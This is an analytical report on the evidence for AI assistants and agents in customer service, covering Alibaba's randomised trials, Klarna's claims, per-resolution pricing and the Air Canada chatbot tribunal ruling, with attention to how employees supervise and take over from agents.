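The best-known evidence comes from technical support for business customers. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 employees as their company introduced an AI assistant. With it, they resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled employees improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced and skilled gained a little speed and lost a little quality. The study's 2023 working paper reported an average gain of 14% and a gain of 34% for novice and low-skilled employees.

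The company gave employees access at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had the assistant with those still waiting for it. This gives weaker evidence than random assignment would, because managers may have started with teams they expected to do well. The assistant was also an early one; a third-party summary, *Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work* (2026), identifies its model as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

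Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, ran a randomised trial of a newer assistant in January and February 2024. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the results for 5,940 employees who had been in the job for less than a year. These employees handled about 2.56 million customer chats about returns, refunds and other problems with orders on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping platform.

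Alibaba gave 2,895 of these employees, chosen at random, an assistant built on its own Qwen language models. Early in each chat, the assistant drafted a diagnosis of the problem and a proposed solution, such as speeding up an exchange. The employee could send a draft with one click, edit it or ignore it. No draft reached a customer unless an employee sent it.

Access to the assistant cut the time to identify the problem by 8.2% and the length of the chat by 1.1%, or about six seconds. Average ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. About 38% of customers came back with the same problem within three days, and the assistant had no detectable effect on that share.

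These effects are small partly because employees used a draft in only 21.5% of chats. Ni and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect of using the drafts. In simplified form,

effect of use = effect of access ÷ increase in use caused by access

This calculation gives a ratings gain of 0.184 points for an employee who goes from never using the drafts to using them in every chat. It assumes that the assistant has no effect on employees who ignore it. Almost 18% of the employees with access never used a draft, and their results did not change significantly, which supports the assumption.

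Even with full use, the estimated effect on retrials was close to zero. Ni and colleagues attribute this to Alibaba's unchanged rules on what employees could offer. An employee can diagnose a problem sooner and apologise more gracefully but still can't give a refund that the rules forbid. A company's view of whether the assistant had improved its service would therefore depend on whether it looked only at ratings, which improved, or only at retrials, which barely changed.

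Employees wrote their own messages in nearly four out of five chats, which also matters for any company considering letting the assistant answer alone. We can't tell how many of the unused drafts were wrong and how many were merely unnecessary. But employees were more likely to use a draft when the assistant had identified the matching issue, so they were filtering out some bad drafts. The trial measured the drafts after this filtering, which an agent working alone would not have.

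### Why the best employees got worse

The effect also varied widely between employees. Ni and colleagues divided them into five equal groups by their earlier customer ratings. When employees had access to the assistant, ratings rose by 0.812 points in the lowest group and fell by 0.283 points in the highest. The highest group's retrial rate rose by 0.9 percentage points.

Some caution about the sizes of these changes is sensible because employees' unusually low or high ratings in one month tend to move back toward the average the next, with or without an assistant. Ni and colleagues compare employees who had the assistant with those who didn't, which should remove this effect if the comparison is made within each group. Still, the changes at both ends are very large compared with the average of 0.042. The direction is easier to believe because Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found small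 declines in quality among the most skilled employees.

The top employees used drafts in 18.3% of their chats, compared with 39.3% in the lowest group, and were more sceptical of them in a survey, so they weren't simply trusting bad drafts too much. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted their routine. Taobao's employees handle between two and three chats at once, on average. When top employees used the drafts, they spent about 24% more time in other chats and took 8.6% longer to reply. About half of their switches were to a chat that was just beginning. Customers may give up and start again if the employee keeps switching to other chats, and among top employees the use of drafts raised retrials within ten minutes by 3.5 percentage points.

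The evidence for the extra time away is fairly weak (p < 0.1), and the researchers present the explanation as suggestive. But a company could act on the result without knowing the cause, by giving the assistant to new employees first and letting the best employees turn it off.

### Help with communication, not with the problem

Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas ran a year-long experiment with 138 employees and over 250,000 conversations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, employees who received suggested replies responded 22% faster and sent more messages. The researchers estimated that an employee with no experience would respond about 70% faster with suggestions, a gain equal to nearly five months' experience. The paper's journal reference number dates from 2022, so the suggestions probably came from a system older than ChatGPT.

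The benefit depended on why the customer contacted the company. When customers wanted to cancel a subscription, the suggestions helped employees find out why and offer an alternative, and customers' sentiment improved. When customers complained repeatedly about problems such as late deliveries, their sentiment barely improved. As at Alibaba, the AI system helped employees communicate but did little about the cause of the complaint.

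Fast replies could even do harm. When a chatbot had already failed to help customers, a very quick reply from the employee who took over made them suspect they were still talking to a bot. A slower reply improved their sentiment.

The Harvard Business School AI Institute advises executives not to replace employees entirely, arguing that assisted employees get better outcomes than automation alone. That may be true, but the experiment had no group of customers served entirely by AI.

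*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* describes a trial at a large European savings bank in which some customers received investment advice straight from an AI system and others received AI advice on which a banker had the final say. The banker's involvement didn't reduce the quality of the advice. It made customers more likely to follow the advice, especially for riskier investments, and they ended up financially better off.

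Customers seem to have followed the banker's advice because a person's involvement made it more appealing. The researchers found that greater perceived accuracy was not the reason. Having a person involved is a benefit when the advice is good, as it was here, but it would presumably make bad advice more appealing too. A banker who approved everything without reading it might reassure customers just as well, so a company could get the commercial benefit of having a person in the loop without any oversight.

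### An agent that answers while an employee supervises

By May 2024, Alibaba had built an agent that could talk to Taobao's customers itself. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a randomised trial of it, held from 15 to 31 August 2024 with 647 employees and 680,676 chats. They don't name the agent's language model, but it can't be newer than the summer of 2024.

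Software first labelled a chat "AI-eligible" if it concerned a standard problem that the agent might be able to solve, and all other chats went to an employee as before. Only 5.8% of chats in the trial were AI-eligible. In those chats, the agent identified the problem, asked the customer questions and applied Taobao's standard procedures.

Each AI-eligible chat also had an assigned employee, who could watch it on a special screen while handling other customers. There were three ways for the employee to end up taking over:

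- In a technical escalation, monitoring software detected that the customer's request had moved beyond what the agent could do.
- In an emotional escalation, the software detected that the customer was frustrated or had doubts about the service.
- In an employee-initiated escalation, the employee stepped in before the software raised an alert.

After any of these, the employee finished the chat. Despite the paper's title, the agent replied without waiting for approval, so the employee's role was human-on-the-loop rather than human-in-the-loop.

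Alibaba assigned 302 employees to this arrangement, and the other 345 handled every chat themselves. The software labelled chats as AI-eligible in both groups, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of problem with and without the agent. They also used data from the two weeks before the trial to account for differences between employees.

| Effect of deploying the agent | AI-eligible chats | Other chats | All chats |
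|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | −16.8% | −1.8% | −3.2% |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | −0.412 | +0.091 | +0.055 (not significant) |
| Retrial rate, in percentage points | +2.3 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) | +0.3 (not significant) |

In AI-eligible chats, customers got answers faster but rated the service 0.412 points lower. That drop is about ten times as large as the gain from giving employees drafts in the earlier trial, although the two trials covered different employees and different mixes of problems. Customers rated only 17% of chats in the Taobao trial, but the share was similar in both groups.

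Wang and colleagues describe the effect on retrials as limited. A retrial meant contacting Taobao again about the same problem within seven days, which 43% of customers did. In AI-eligible chats, the retrial rate rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −0.6 to 5.2). When the researchers repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points. So the agent may well have left slightly more problems unsolved.

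An employee supervised the agent in every chat it handled, so the trial compares supervised AI with employees working alone and can't show how much the supervision contributed. Supervisors took control of 65% of the AI-eligible chats. The agent finished the other 35%, about 2% of all chats, without a supervisor stepping in.

### What happened after each kind of escalation

Wang and colleagues then looked at the agent's chats by type of escalation. They paired each chat with one that an employee in the other group had handled alone. The two chats in each pair involved similar problems, customers and employees, and the customers' first messages were similar in mood and urgency.

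| How the chat went | Share of chats | Duration | Retrial rate | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +19.1% | no detectable change | no detectable change |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Employee-initiated escalation | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (p < 0.1) | −0.524 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −64.6% | no detectable change | −0.858 |

The reported differences in duration need a small correction. The researchers analysed the logarithm of duration and read the coefficients as percentages, which works well only for small changes. A coefficient of −0.646 means that chats with no escalation were about 48% shorter, and one of 0.408 means that emotional escalations took about 50% longer. The other two corrected figures are 21% and 10%.

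When the agent ran into something it couldn't do, an employee could usually fix the problem. The customer waited longer but was no less satisfied. This is good evidence that escalation protects against the agent's technical limits, at least when software can detect them early.

The result for emotional escalations looks much worse, but it isn't part of the randomised comparison, because Alibaba randomised only which employees had the agent. The researchers could match chats only on how they began. A chat with the agent counts as an emotional escalation only if the customer later became frustrated or suspicious, while many of the chats it was paired with presumably stayed pleasant. Frustrated customers tend to give low ratings whoever is helping them, so some of the 0.928-point gap would exist even if the employee had taken over at the ideal moment.

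For chats with no escalation, this bias should run the other way and raise ratings, because these chats went smoothly enough that neither the software nor the employee stepped in. Their ratings were still 0.858 points lower than those of similar chats with employees.

Multiplying each group's change in rating by its share of chats gives a total change of −0.447, close to the −0.412 in the randomised comparison. Chats with no escalation account for about two-thirds of that total and emotional escalations for less than a fifth, so eliminating the decline among emotional escalations would still leave most of the overall decline. This calculation assumes that customers in each group were equally likely to leave a rating.

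Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the agent's communication style, because customers whose chats weren't escalated were no more likely to come back with the same problem. That's plausible, but customers may also have guessed they were talking to a machine and disliked that, or found such a short chat dismissive. A company could test this by randomly varying the agent's wording and pace. Better escalation rules wouldn't help, because nothing in these chats triggered escalation.

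### Late takeovers and reduced effort

The researchers think emotional escalations had poor results mainly because the employee arrived too late. Technical and employee-initiated escalations tended to happen early in the chat, when customers were only moderately annoyed. Emotional ones happened later, after several useless exchanges with the agent.

Employees also seemed to try less hard in these chats. After taking over, they sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with about 10 after the other kinds of escalation. A language model graded the transcripts, and its grades indicated that employees asked fewer useful questions, offered less specific solutions and took less initiative. Human graders who checked a sample mostly agreed with those grades. The employees showed as much empathy as in other escalations.

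Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, explains in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that employees put in less effort because they know how hard it is to win back an angry customer. She connects this to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they believe their actions make no difference.

Employees put in modestly less effort after emotional escalations than after technical ones, sending about one fewer message per chat. Some of the other evidence for this difference is weak. Employees contributed 43% of the exchanges in chats with an emotional escalation and 65% in those with a technical one, but their share would be lower after any late takeover, because the AI agent has already had more exchanges with the customer. Their replies were less than a second slower on average after emotional escalations, which could easily be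 chance. Learned helplessness may explain the difference, but employees may also have had fewer questions left to ask, or customers may have left sooner.

Pay may also explain some of the lower quality of AI-eligible chats. Alibaba paid employees for each of these chats whether the AI agent or the employee finished it. For other chats, it multiplied their pay by a quality bonus. If good work on AI-eligible chats earned no such bonus, an employee with three chats open had a financial reason to concentrate on any that weren't AI-eligible. Pay can't explain why employees made less effort in emotional escalations than in technical ones, since it was the same for both.

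Employee-initiated escalations had a smaller fall in ratings than emotional ones, and possibly fewer retrials. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that stepping in early helps. However, employees chose which chats to take over, and may have chosen those they thought they could save. A better test would have the software raise its alerts earlier in a random half of chats and compare the two halves, including chats that never escalate. Earlier alerts would also be more frequent, so the test would have to count the extra work for employees.

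### The benefit to other customers

Employees who supervised the agent did better in the chats they handled themselves, where ratings rose by 0.091 points and duration fell by 1.8%. Both results come from the randomised comparison, so they are more reliable than the results for each kind of escalation.

Wang and colleagues found that these employees switched away from a customer less often and spent about six seconds less in other chats while the customer waited. Six seconds is a small part of the 213 seconds employees spent away from an average chat, so the higher ratings may have other causes, such as the quality bonus on these chats.

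There were about sixteen times as many of these other chats, so a small benefit in each could outweigh a large loss in AI-eligible chats. Weighted by their share of chats in the trial, the two effects add up to a gain of about 0.06 points per chat, close to the measured 0.055. But customers with standard problems were less satisfied so that other customers could have more of an employee's attention.

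If both effects stayed the same size, ratings would fall overall once more than about 18% of chats were AI-eligible. But the effects would probably change, because employees would have more time for their other customers, while the agent would have to take on less standard problems. Alibaba extended the agent to all employees the day after the trial ended, which suggests it considered the combined result good enough.

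A company could also have some employees supervise the agent full-time. They might notice frustration sooner, but they would lose touch with ordinary cases, as Bainbridge feared plant operators would. Lu adds that they would spend all day with customers who were already angry, and thinks they would need extra training, incentives and recognition. Having the same employees supervise the agent and handle chats themselves preserves their skills and the benefit to other chats, but makes them more likely to step in late.

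Lu also concludes that full automation of customer service is still far away. This fits the results of the trial, but the agent dates from May 2024. Newer models that can handle more kinds of request should make technical escalations, the largest group, less common. It's less clear that newer models would improve the ratings of chats the agent already finished alone.

### A chatbot that answers before the sale

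Trials of AI systems that answer customers without a supervising employee are easier to find in sales. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a chatbot on a large cross-border shopping platform in September and October 2023. The chatbot answered questions about products, prices and delivery in many languages. Of the 44,614 consumers in the main comparison, about two-thirds got the chatbot and the rest got an automatic message that no customer service was available. Consumers with the chatbot spent 16.3% more than those without it.

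This comparison is with no service at all, so it can't show whether the chatbot is better or worse than a person. The platform also tried having employees answer every question, and having the chatbot answer first and pass what it couldn't resolve to employees. The table shows all four arrangements, with some figures calculated from the differences that Fang and colleagues report.

| Who answered | Consumers | Average spending | Compared with no service |
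|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15,457 | $1.69 | – |
| Employees | 15,579 | $1.89 | +12% |
| Chatbot alone | 29,157 | $1.96 | +16% |
| Chatbot first, employees when needed | 14,888 | $2.11 | +25% |

Consumers served only by the chatbot spent 3.7% more than those served by employees, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Fang and colleagues conclude that the chatbot matched the quality of human service. Their data are consistent with that, but also with the chatbot selling anywhere from about 6% less to 14% more than employees.

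The arrangement that used both did best, with spending 11.5% higher than with employees alone (p < 0.1). Comparing the last two rows best shows the effect of removing employees. Spending was about 15 cents per consumer, or 7%, lower when no employee could take over. Spending varies enough between consumers that this difference could be due to chance, so the trial is suggestive but not conclusive evidence that escalation is worth having even for simple questions.

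Higher spending also doesn't prove better service, since a chatbot could sell more by giving clear answers or by promising things that aren't true. The platform didn't share the conversations with the researchers, so they couldn't check. They looked for signs of disappointment afterwards and found no significant change in returns, while the share of positive reviews rose by 4.5% (p < 0.1). These results are somewhat reassuring, but only about 3,000 consumers in the main comparison bought anything, so the study could have missed a modest rise in returns. One of the researchers worked for the platform and two had been its consultants.

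Questions before a sale are also a favourable case for an AI system, because customers can check the product page before they buy, whereas a customer who is refused a refund has no similar way to check the answer.

### Agents that decide about money

The same platform tested an agent on chargebacks, disputes in which a customer asks their bank or card company to reverse a payment. To keep the money, the seller has to gather evidence and write a defence. The trial ran from October to December 2023 with over 30,000 consumers. Sellers could respond first, and if they did nothing, either outsourced employees or the agent took over.

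The platform's own analysts found that the agent raised the success rate by 15%, but they reported no test of statistical significance. The employees were also a weak standard for comparison, because there were only three to five of them and they handled most cases with general templates. The agent had an obvious advantage because it wrote a separate defence for every case, which the employees didn't have time to do.

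A success in this trial means that the customer didn't get their money back. This may be the right outcome when the claim is false, but a persuasive defence can also defeat a valid claim. The success rate includes both kinds of case, so a company that used it to evaluate the agent would count some of its customers' losses as improvements.

*When AI Decides* (Fang, Yuan and Zhang) studies the setting closest to the refund cases that customer service agents now handle. It reports a randomised trial involving nearly one million customers of a global e-commerce platform. In one group, customers had to return the product to get a refund, as they normally would. In the other, an AI system examined the evidence, which could include images, and offered a partial refund that let the customer keep the product.

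The platform paid out more in refunds but spent less on processing returns, and customers made more purchases afterwards. The researchers estimate that the policy increased profits. They also found signs of strategic behaviour, which might include customers claiming refunds for products they were happy with. An employee reviewing each claim might notice such customers, or might miss them just as often.

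The trial changed both the kind of refund customers were offered and who made the decision. Many people would rather keep a slightly damaged kettle and get £15 than post it back, whoever makes the offer. The trial therefore supports the policy as a whole, but it can't show that the AI system decided cases as well as an employee would have. Testing that would require a third group, in which employees offered the same partial refunds. The abstract also doesn't report effect sizes, so it's hard to judge how much the strategic behaviour cost.

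### Telling customers that they are talking to a machine

*Machines vs. Humans* (2019) directly tested how much customers care whether a person is involved, a question raised by both the low ratings on Taobao and the banker's appeal in the savings bank trial. Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive sales calls from either chatbots or employees.

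When the chatbot didn't disclose that it was a machine, it sold as much as proficient employees and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosing this at the start reduced purchases by almost 80%. Customers who knew thought the same chatbot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

This very large effect comes from unrequested sales calls, which people have more reason to end quickly than a conversation they started themselves to get help with a broken kettle. The calls also followed a fixed structure and used technology from before ChatGPT. The effect was smaller for customers who had dealt with AI systems before, and far more people have done so by now. Disclosure, which the law may require, is therefore unlikely to reduce a company's sales by 80%. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) reports a seller's own unreviewed trial of its Javo sales agent on 100 websites between May and September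 2026. The trial can't measure the effect of disclosure on current customers because every agent introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant.

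## Company figures and surveys

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said its AI assistant had 2.3 million conversations in its first month, more than three times as many as in the whole Taobao trial of the supervised agent. But company figures rarely come with a proper comparison group.

### Resolution, containment and deflection

Containment is the share of contacts that never reach an employee. Resolution is the share in which the AI agent solves the customer's problem. Deflection is the share that employees would have handled without the agent. Companies don't always use the terms this way, and some use "deflection" to mean containment.

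Containment is the easiest to measure because software can log every transfer to an employee. Suppose 1,000 customers contact a shop in a week and 700 of them never reach an employee. The shop can truthfully report 70% containment. But if 200 of the 700 gave up and another 150 came back within a week with the same problem, the agent solved the problems of at most 350 customers, a resolution rate of at most 35%.

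The true rate could be lower still, because a failure can look the same as a solved problem in the shop's records. For example, if the agent wrongly says it is too late to get a refund for the kettle, the customer may believe it, thank it and never come back.

Failures can even raise the containment rate. If the agent also keeps the 150 returning customers from reaching an employee, the shop has contained 850 of 1,150 contacts, or 74%. Counting customers instead of contacts would avoid this.

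A high return rate doesn't prove that the agent is worse than an employee, though. In Alibaba's trial of AI drafts, more than a third of customers came back even though employees sent every message. To judge its agent, the shop needs the return rate for employees who handle the same kinds of problem.

Deflection depends on what would have happened without the agent, which nobody can observe. Perhaps only 800 of the 1,000 customers would have contacted the shop, and the other 200 asked the agent something they would otherwise have looked up. Employees now handle 300 contacts instead of 800, so the agent saved them 500 contacts, not 700. The shop could estimate the 800 from the weeks before launch, but a postal strike or a sale would skew the estimate. Withholding the agent from a random group of customers would be more reliable.

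### Klarna's first month

Klarna announced on 27 February 2024 that its assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats. It said the assistant did as much work as 700 full-time employees and that customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11. It also said that repeat inquiries fell by 25% and that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with employees. Klarna expected the assistant to improve its 2024 profit by $40 million. OpenAI, which supplied the assistant's model, repeats the main claims in a customer story titled *Klarna*.

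The two-thirds figure counts conversations the assistant had, which can include ones it passed on to an employee, so it is not a containment or resolution rate. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the assistant, found that it recited the company's documents accurately and quickly sent him to an employee. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) quotes him describing it as basically "a filter to get to customer support". If Klarna counted chats like his, the assistant completed fewer than two-thirds of all chats alone.

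Klarna's figure of 700 employees is easier to check for plausibility. At 160 hours a month each, 700 people work 112,000 hours, or just under three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. If employees had spent 11 minutes on each conversation and handled one at a time, the work would have taken about 2,600 people. The figure of 700 therefore isn't obviously inflated, and it may allow for employees who handle several chats at once or for waiting time within the 11 minutes.

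But doing the work of 700 employees does not necessarily mean replacing them. Klarna had already stopped most hiring, and its headcount had fallen during 2023. *Klarna froze hiring because of AI* (Hogg, 2024) reports that a spokesperson told Fortune AI did not directly explain that fall. The company said AI let it grow without adding people as quickly.

Equal satisfaction is limited evidence that the assistant serves customers as well as employees do, because the two probably dealt with different problems. Suppose employees would average 4.5 out of 5 on easy questions and 4.0 on hard ones. If the assistant answers only the easy questions and averages 4.0, and employees answer only the hard ones, satisfaction is equal even though the assistant scores half a point lower than employees would on the same questions. Alibaba's randomised comparison avoided this problem, and its customers rated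 the agent lower.

Klarna's fall in repeat inquiries would be the most impressive result if it held up, since neither of Alibaba's trials found any improvement in repeat inquiries. But to interpret it, we would need to know the starting rate, how long Klarna waited for customers to return, and whether it counted those who phoned after an unsuccessful chat.

### What Klarna changed in 2025

In May 2025 Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost when organising customer service, which resulted in "lower quality". He said customers should always be able to reach a person. Many people took this to mean that Klarna's attempt to use AI had failed and that the company had gone back to employees.

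The change was much smaller than that. Klarna had two people working in its new freelance arrangement at the time, according to Ivanova, and described itself as "very much still AI-first". It was still not replacing employees who left other parts of the company. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Siemiatkowski hoped the freelancers would eventually replace the few thousand people who worked for Klarna through outsourcing companies.

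Klarna's assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries, a spokesperson told the trade publication CX Dive (2025). Customers could already choose to speak to an employee when the assistant launched in 2024, Direct Selling News reported at the time. In 2025, Klarna made a firmer promise of that access and planned to spend more on the people who provided it.

The spokesperson also said that response times had improved by 82% and repeat problems had fallen by 25% since launch. The 82% matches the first month's fall from 11 minutes to two, and the other two figures are also the same as that month's. Klarna's results may have been unusually stable for over a year, or the company may have been repeating its old figures.

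Siemiatkowski's remark about lower quality deserves some weight because it was embarrassing for the company. It is hard to reconcile with Klarna's statement in its first-quarter report that the assistant had caused no drop in customer satisfaction. One possible explanation is that most customers ask simple questions and are content with quick answers, so average satisfaction stays steady while people with difficult problems get worse service. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said customers had complained about generic answers and an assistant that couldn't handle complicated questions.

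When a company promises customers access to a person, an employee joins only if the customer asks. Nobody has to check the conversations that the assistant finishes alone, so the promise itself doesn't put a human in the loop. Access to a person helps a customer who is stuck or angry, but not one who believes a wrong answer.

### Klarna's later figures

By November 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time employees and had saved $60 million. Siemiatkowski also said hiring wasn't the right approach at that point, according to Observer's *Klarna's First Public Earnings Report* (2025). These statements suggest that Klarna had not given up on AI six months earlier.

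In the same quarter, Klarna's spending on customer service and operations rose to $50 million, from $42 million a year earlier (CX Dive, 2025). Active users grew by 32% to 114 million, so spending per active user fell by about 10%, from roughly 49 cents to 44 cents for the quarter. The rise in total spending therefore doesn't refute the claimed savings. Without the assistant, spending per user might have risen, or it might have fallen anyway as the company grew. The category also includes operations other than customer service, so this calculation is only a rough check.

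Growth also makes the 22% rise from 700 to 853 harder to interpret, because an assistant that handles the same share of a larger number of inquiries does more work without getting any better.

Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, which its board signed in February 2026, describes the assistant as available around the clock in more than 25 markets. If the assistant can't solve a problem, customers can ask for an employee or request a callback. Klarna surveys customers after phone calls and chats with its first-line support, asking how satisfied they were and whether their issue was resolved. The second question is a better measure than containment because a customer who never reached an employee can still answer no. But people who gave up may not answer the survey.

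In February 2026, Klarna reported that its headcount had fallen 49% since 2022 while revenue grew 104%, and credited AI for the higher productivity. Computer Weekly reported a drop from about 5,500 employees to below 3,000 and attributed it to people leaving without being replaced. Revenue per employee reached nearly $1.4 million in the first quarter of 2026, four times its 2022 level (Klarna, 2026). By the third quarter, the company had 122 million active consumers and quarterly revenue of about $1 billion (Klarna, 2026).

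These figures are weak evidence about customer service. Klarna's revenue per employee rises when it lends more money, regardless of who answers customers' chats. Its headcount also presumably excludes outsourced workers, so the ratio would be much the same whether an AI assistant or an outside call centre served customers.

Klarna also had reasons to present the assistant favourably. It was preparing to go public, which it did in September 2025, and Leggett wondered how far the cost savings had been "optics" for investors. OpenAI had a product to sell. The numbers may still be accurate, but neither company had much reason to publish less flattering ones.

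### Salesforce and Commonwealth Bank

Salesforce uses Agentforce, an agent product it sells, on its own help site. In February 2025 it reported that the agent had handled 380,000 conversations there and resolved 84% of them, with only 2% of requests needing an employee. The resulting 98% containment rate includes the remaining 14%, or about 53,000 conversations, which were neither resolved nor escalated. Some of those customers may have found the answer elsewhere, but others may have just left.

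Later that year Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, said in a podcast interview that he had cut the support workforce from 9,000 to about 5,000 because he needed fewer people. Salesforce said that support cases had declined, that it no longer filled every vacancy and that it had moved hundreds of employees to other work, so the reduction of about 4,000 does not mean that 4,000 people were dismissed.

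Salesforce's customers are also unusually good at checking the agent's answers. Many are administrators who run its software for their employers, so they can try a setting the agent suggests and see whether it works. In this respect, they are more like programmers using a coding tool than someone whose refund an agent has refused.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an automated voice system, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August, the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. It said its assessment had not adequately considered all relevant business considerations and that the jobs were not redundant.

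Both sides' figures could have been right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that calls rose from 50,000 to 55,000 a week and the voice system answered 2,000 of them. The system would have reduced employees' calls by 2,000 a week, and employees would still have had 3,000 more to answer than before. The reversal shows that the bank misjudged how many employees it needed, but it doesn't show that the voice system failed. It also shows the value of having people outside management who can see the queue and dispute the company's account.

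### Paying by the resolution

Some suppliers now charge businesses for each problem their agent resolves, so the bill depends on how the supplier defines a resolution. In 2025, Intercom charged $0.99 per resolution by its support agent, Fin. It counted a resolution if the customer confirmed that the answer was satisfactory or left after the agent's last answer without asking for more help.

The second condition makes billing practical because satisfied customers often close the window without saying anything, but dissatisfied customers do this too. If a supplier charged $0.99 for each of the 700 contained contacts in the earlier example, the shop would pay $693, or $1.98 for each of the 350 problems solved. That is twice the advertised price, though it could still be cheap compared with an employee's time.

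Charging per resolution moves some risk to the supplier. A shop that pays per conversation is charged even when the agent says it can't help. If the shop pays per resolution instead, the supplier still pays to run the model but earns nothing when the customer then asks for an employee. The supplier therefore has a good reason to make its agent answer more questions.

Confident mistakes are different because the supplier still collects its fee. If the agent wrongly refuses the £40 kettle refund and the customer gives up, the customer loses £40. If the agent refunds £140 instead of £40, the customer leaves happy and the shop loses £100. Unless the contract makes the supplier pay for wrong answers, the fee gives it no direct reason to prevent either mistake.

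The fee can also discourage escalation. The first of the two agents compared earlier got 20 of 100 cases wrong, while the second made no mistakes but escalated 25. The second was far cheaper overall, because a mistake cost ten times as much as an escalation. But if nobody notices the 20 mistakes, the supplier earns $99 from the first agent and only $74.25 from the second.

Suppliers do have a longer-term reason to be accurate, because a shop can cancel if it finds too many mistakes, but the shop has to find them first. It could have employees check a random sample of billed resolutions, withhold payment for any that were wrong, and wait a week before counting a case as solved. It could also pay a small fee when the agent correctly escalates a case, so that the supplier still earns something.

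### What customers say they want

Surveys fairly consistently find that customers want access to people, but many of these surveys come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. In March 2025, Five9, which sells software for contact centres, reported that 86% of customers considered empathy and human connection more important than a quick response. Verint, which also sells customer service software, reported in 2024 that more than two-thirds of customers had had a bad experience with a chatbot. Their most common complaint was that the chatbot couldn't answer their questions. CX Dive cited both surveys in its account of Klarna's change of plan.

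In Five9's survey, people chose between empathy and speed without having to wait for either. Someone who values human connection may still prefer an immediate answer from a machine to 20 minutes on hold, especially to find out when a payment is due. Verint's figure covers any bad experience a customer could remember, perhaps with a chatbot from years ago, so it doesn't measure how often current agents fail.

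In a December 2023 survey of 5,728 customers by Gartner, a firm that sells research and advice to businesses, 64% said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. The most common worry was that it would become harder to reach a person. The survey took place before most customers had dealt with an agent that could do more than answer questions.

What people do doesn't always match what they say in surveys. Consumers in the shopping-platform trial spent roughly as much with a chatbot alone as with employees, and Taobao's customers rated the agent lower but were not detectably more likely to come back with the same problem. But in Luo and colleagues' trial of sales calls, customers acted on their dislike once they knew the caller was a machine.

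Klarna's two-thirds figure may not show that customers are happy to use an assistant, even though they can ask for an employee. People usually start with whatever a company puts in front of them, and a button for an employee is less useful if it is hard to find or leads to a long queue. A better test of preference would offer both options side by side, show the expected wait for each, and record which one customers chose for which problem.

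Customers who use an assistant most of the time may also want a person to be available. A customer might need an employee for one problem in twenty and care a great deal about that one. A low rate of requests for employees therefore doesn't show that a company can safely remove the option.

### What companies say about their agents

Surveys of companies tend to measure plans and returns more than supervision. In 2025 IBM, which sells AI systems and consulting, published a survey of 2,000 chief executives. According to Ivanova, only one in four AI projects had delivered the promised return, and 16% had spread across the whole company. Almost two-thirds of the executives said that fear of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the benefits.

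This survey covered AI projects of all kinds, so a disappointing sales forecasting tool would count alongside a failed support agent. Chief executives are also removed from daily customer service, so they may know whether a project met its budget but not whether an employee reads refund decisions before customers receive them.

In Gartner's March 2025 poll of 163 customer service leaders, 95% planned to keep human employees. Completely replacing employees therefore looks unlikely in the near term, but the figure is little evidence of how much people check AI agents' work. A company can keep hundreds of employees for difficult cases while its agent settles thousands of simple ones without human review.

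Pan and colleagues' study of deployed systems comes closer, finding that most relied mainly on human evaluation. But it counted systems rather than companies, and human evaluation can mean reading a sample of finished work as well as approving each case. To find out how many companies have removed human checkers, a survey would have to ask about particular actions, such as what share of last month's refund refusals an employee read before the customer did.

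## Failures, rulings and legal duties

Documented cases show what an uncaught mistake can do, but not how often agents make one. A case usually becomes public because someone noticed the mistake and complained, and people rarely write about the questions an agent answers correctly.

### A wrong answer about an airfare

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline didn't accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused.

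No employee had to read the chatbot's answer before Moffatt relied on it, but employees had two chances to correct the mistake. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt also phoned the airline on 11 November and learned that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way, but there is no evidence that they discussed claiming it afterwards. In February 2023, another employee saw a screenshot of the answer and admitted that it contained "misleading words", but the airline didn't pay.

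Moffatt took the case to the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, a description that people often wrongly attribute to the airline. The tribunal rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

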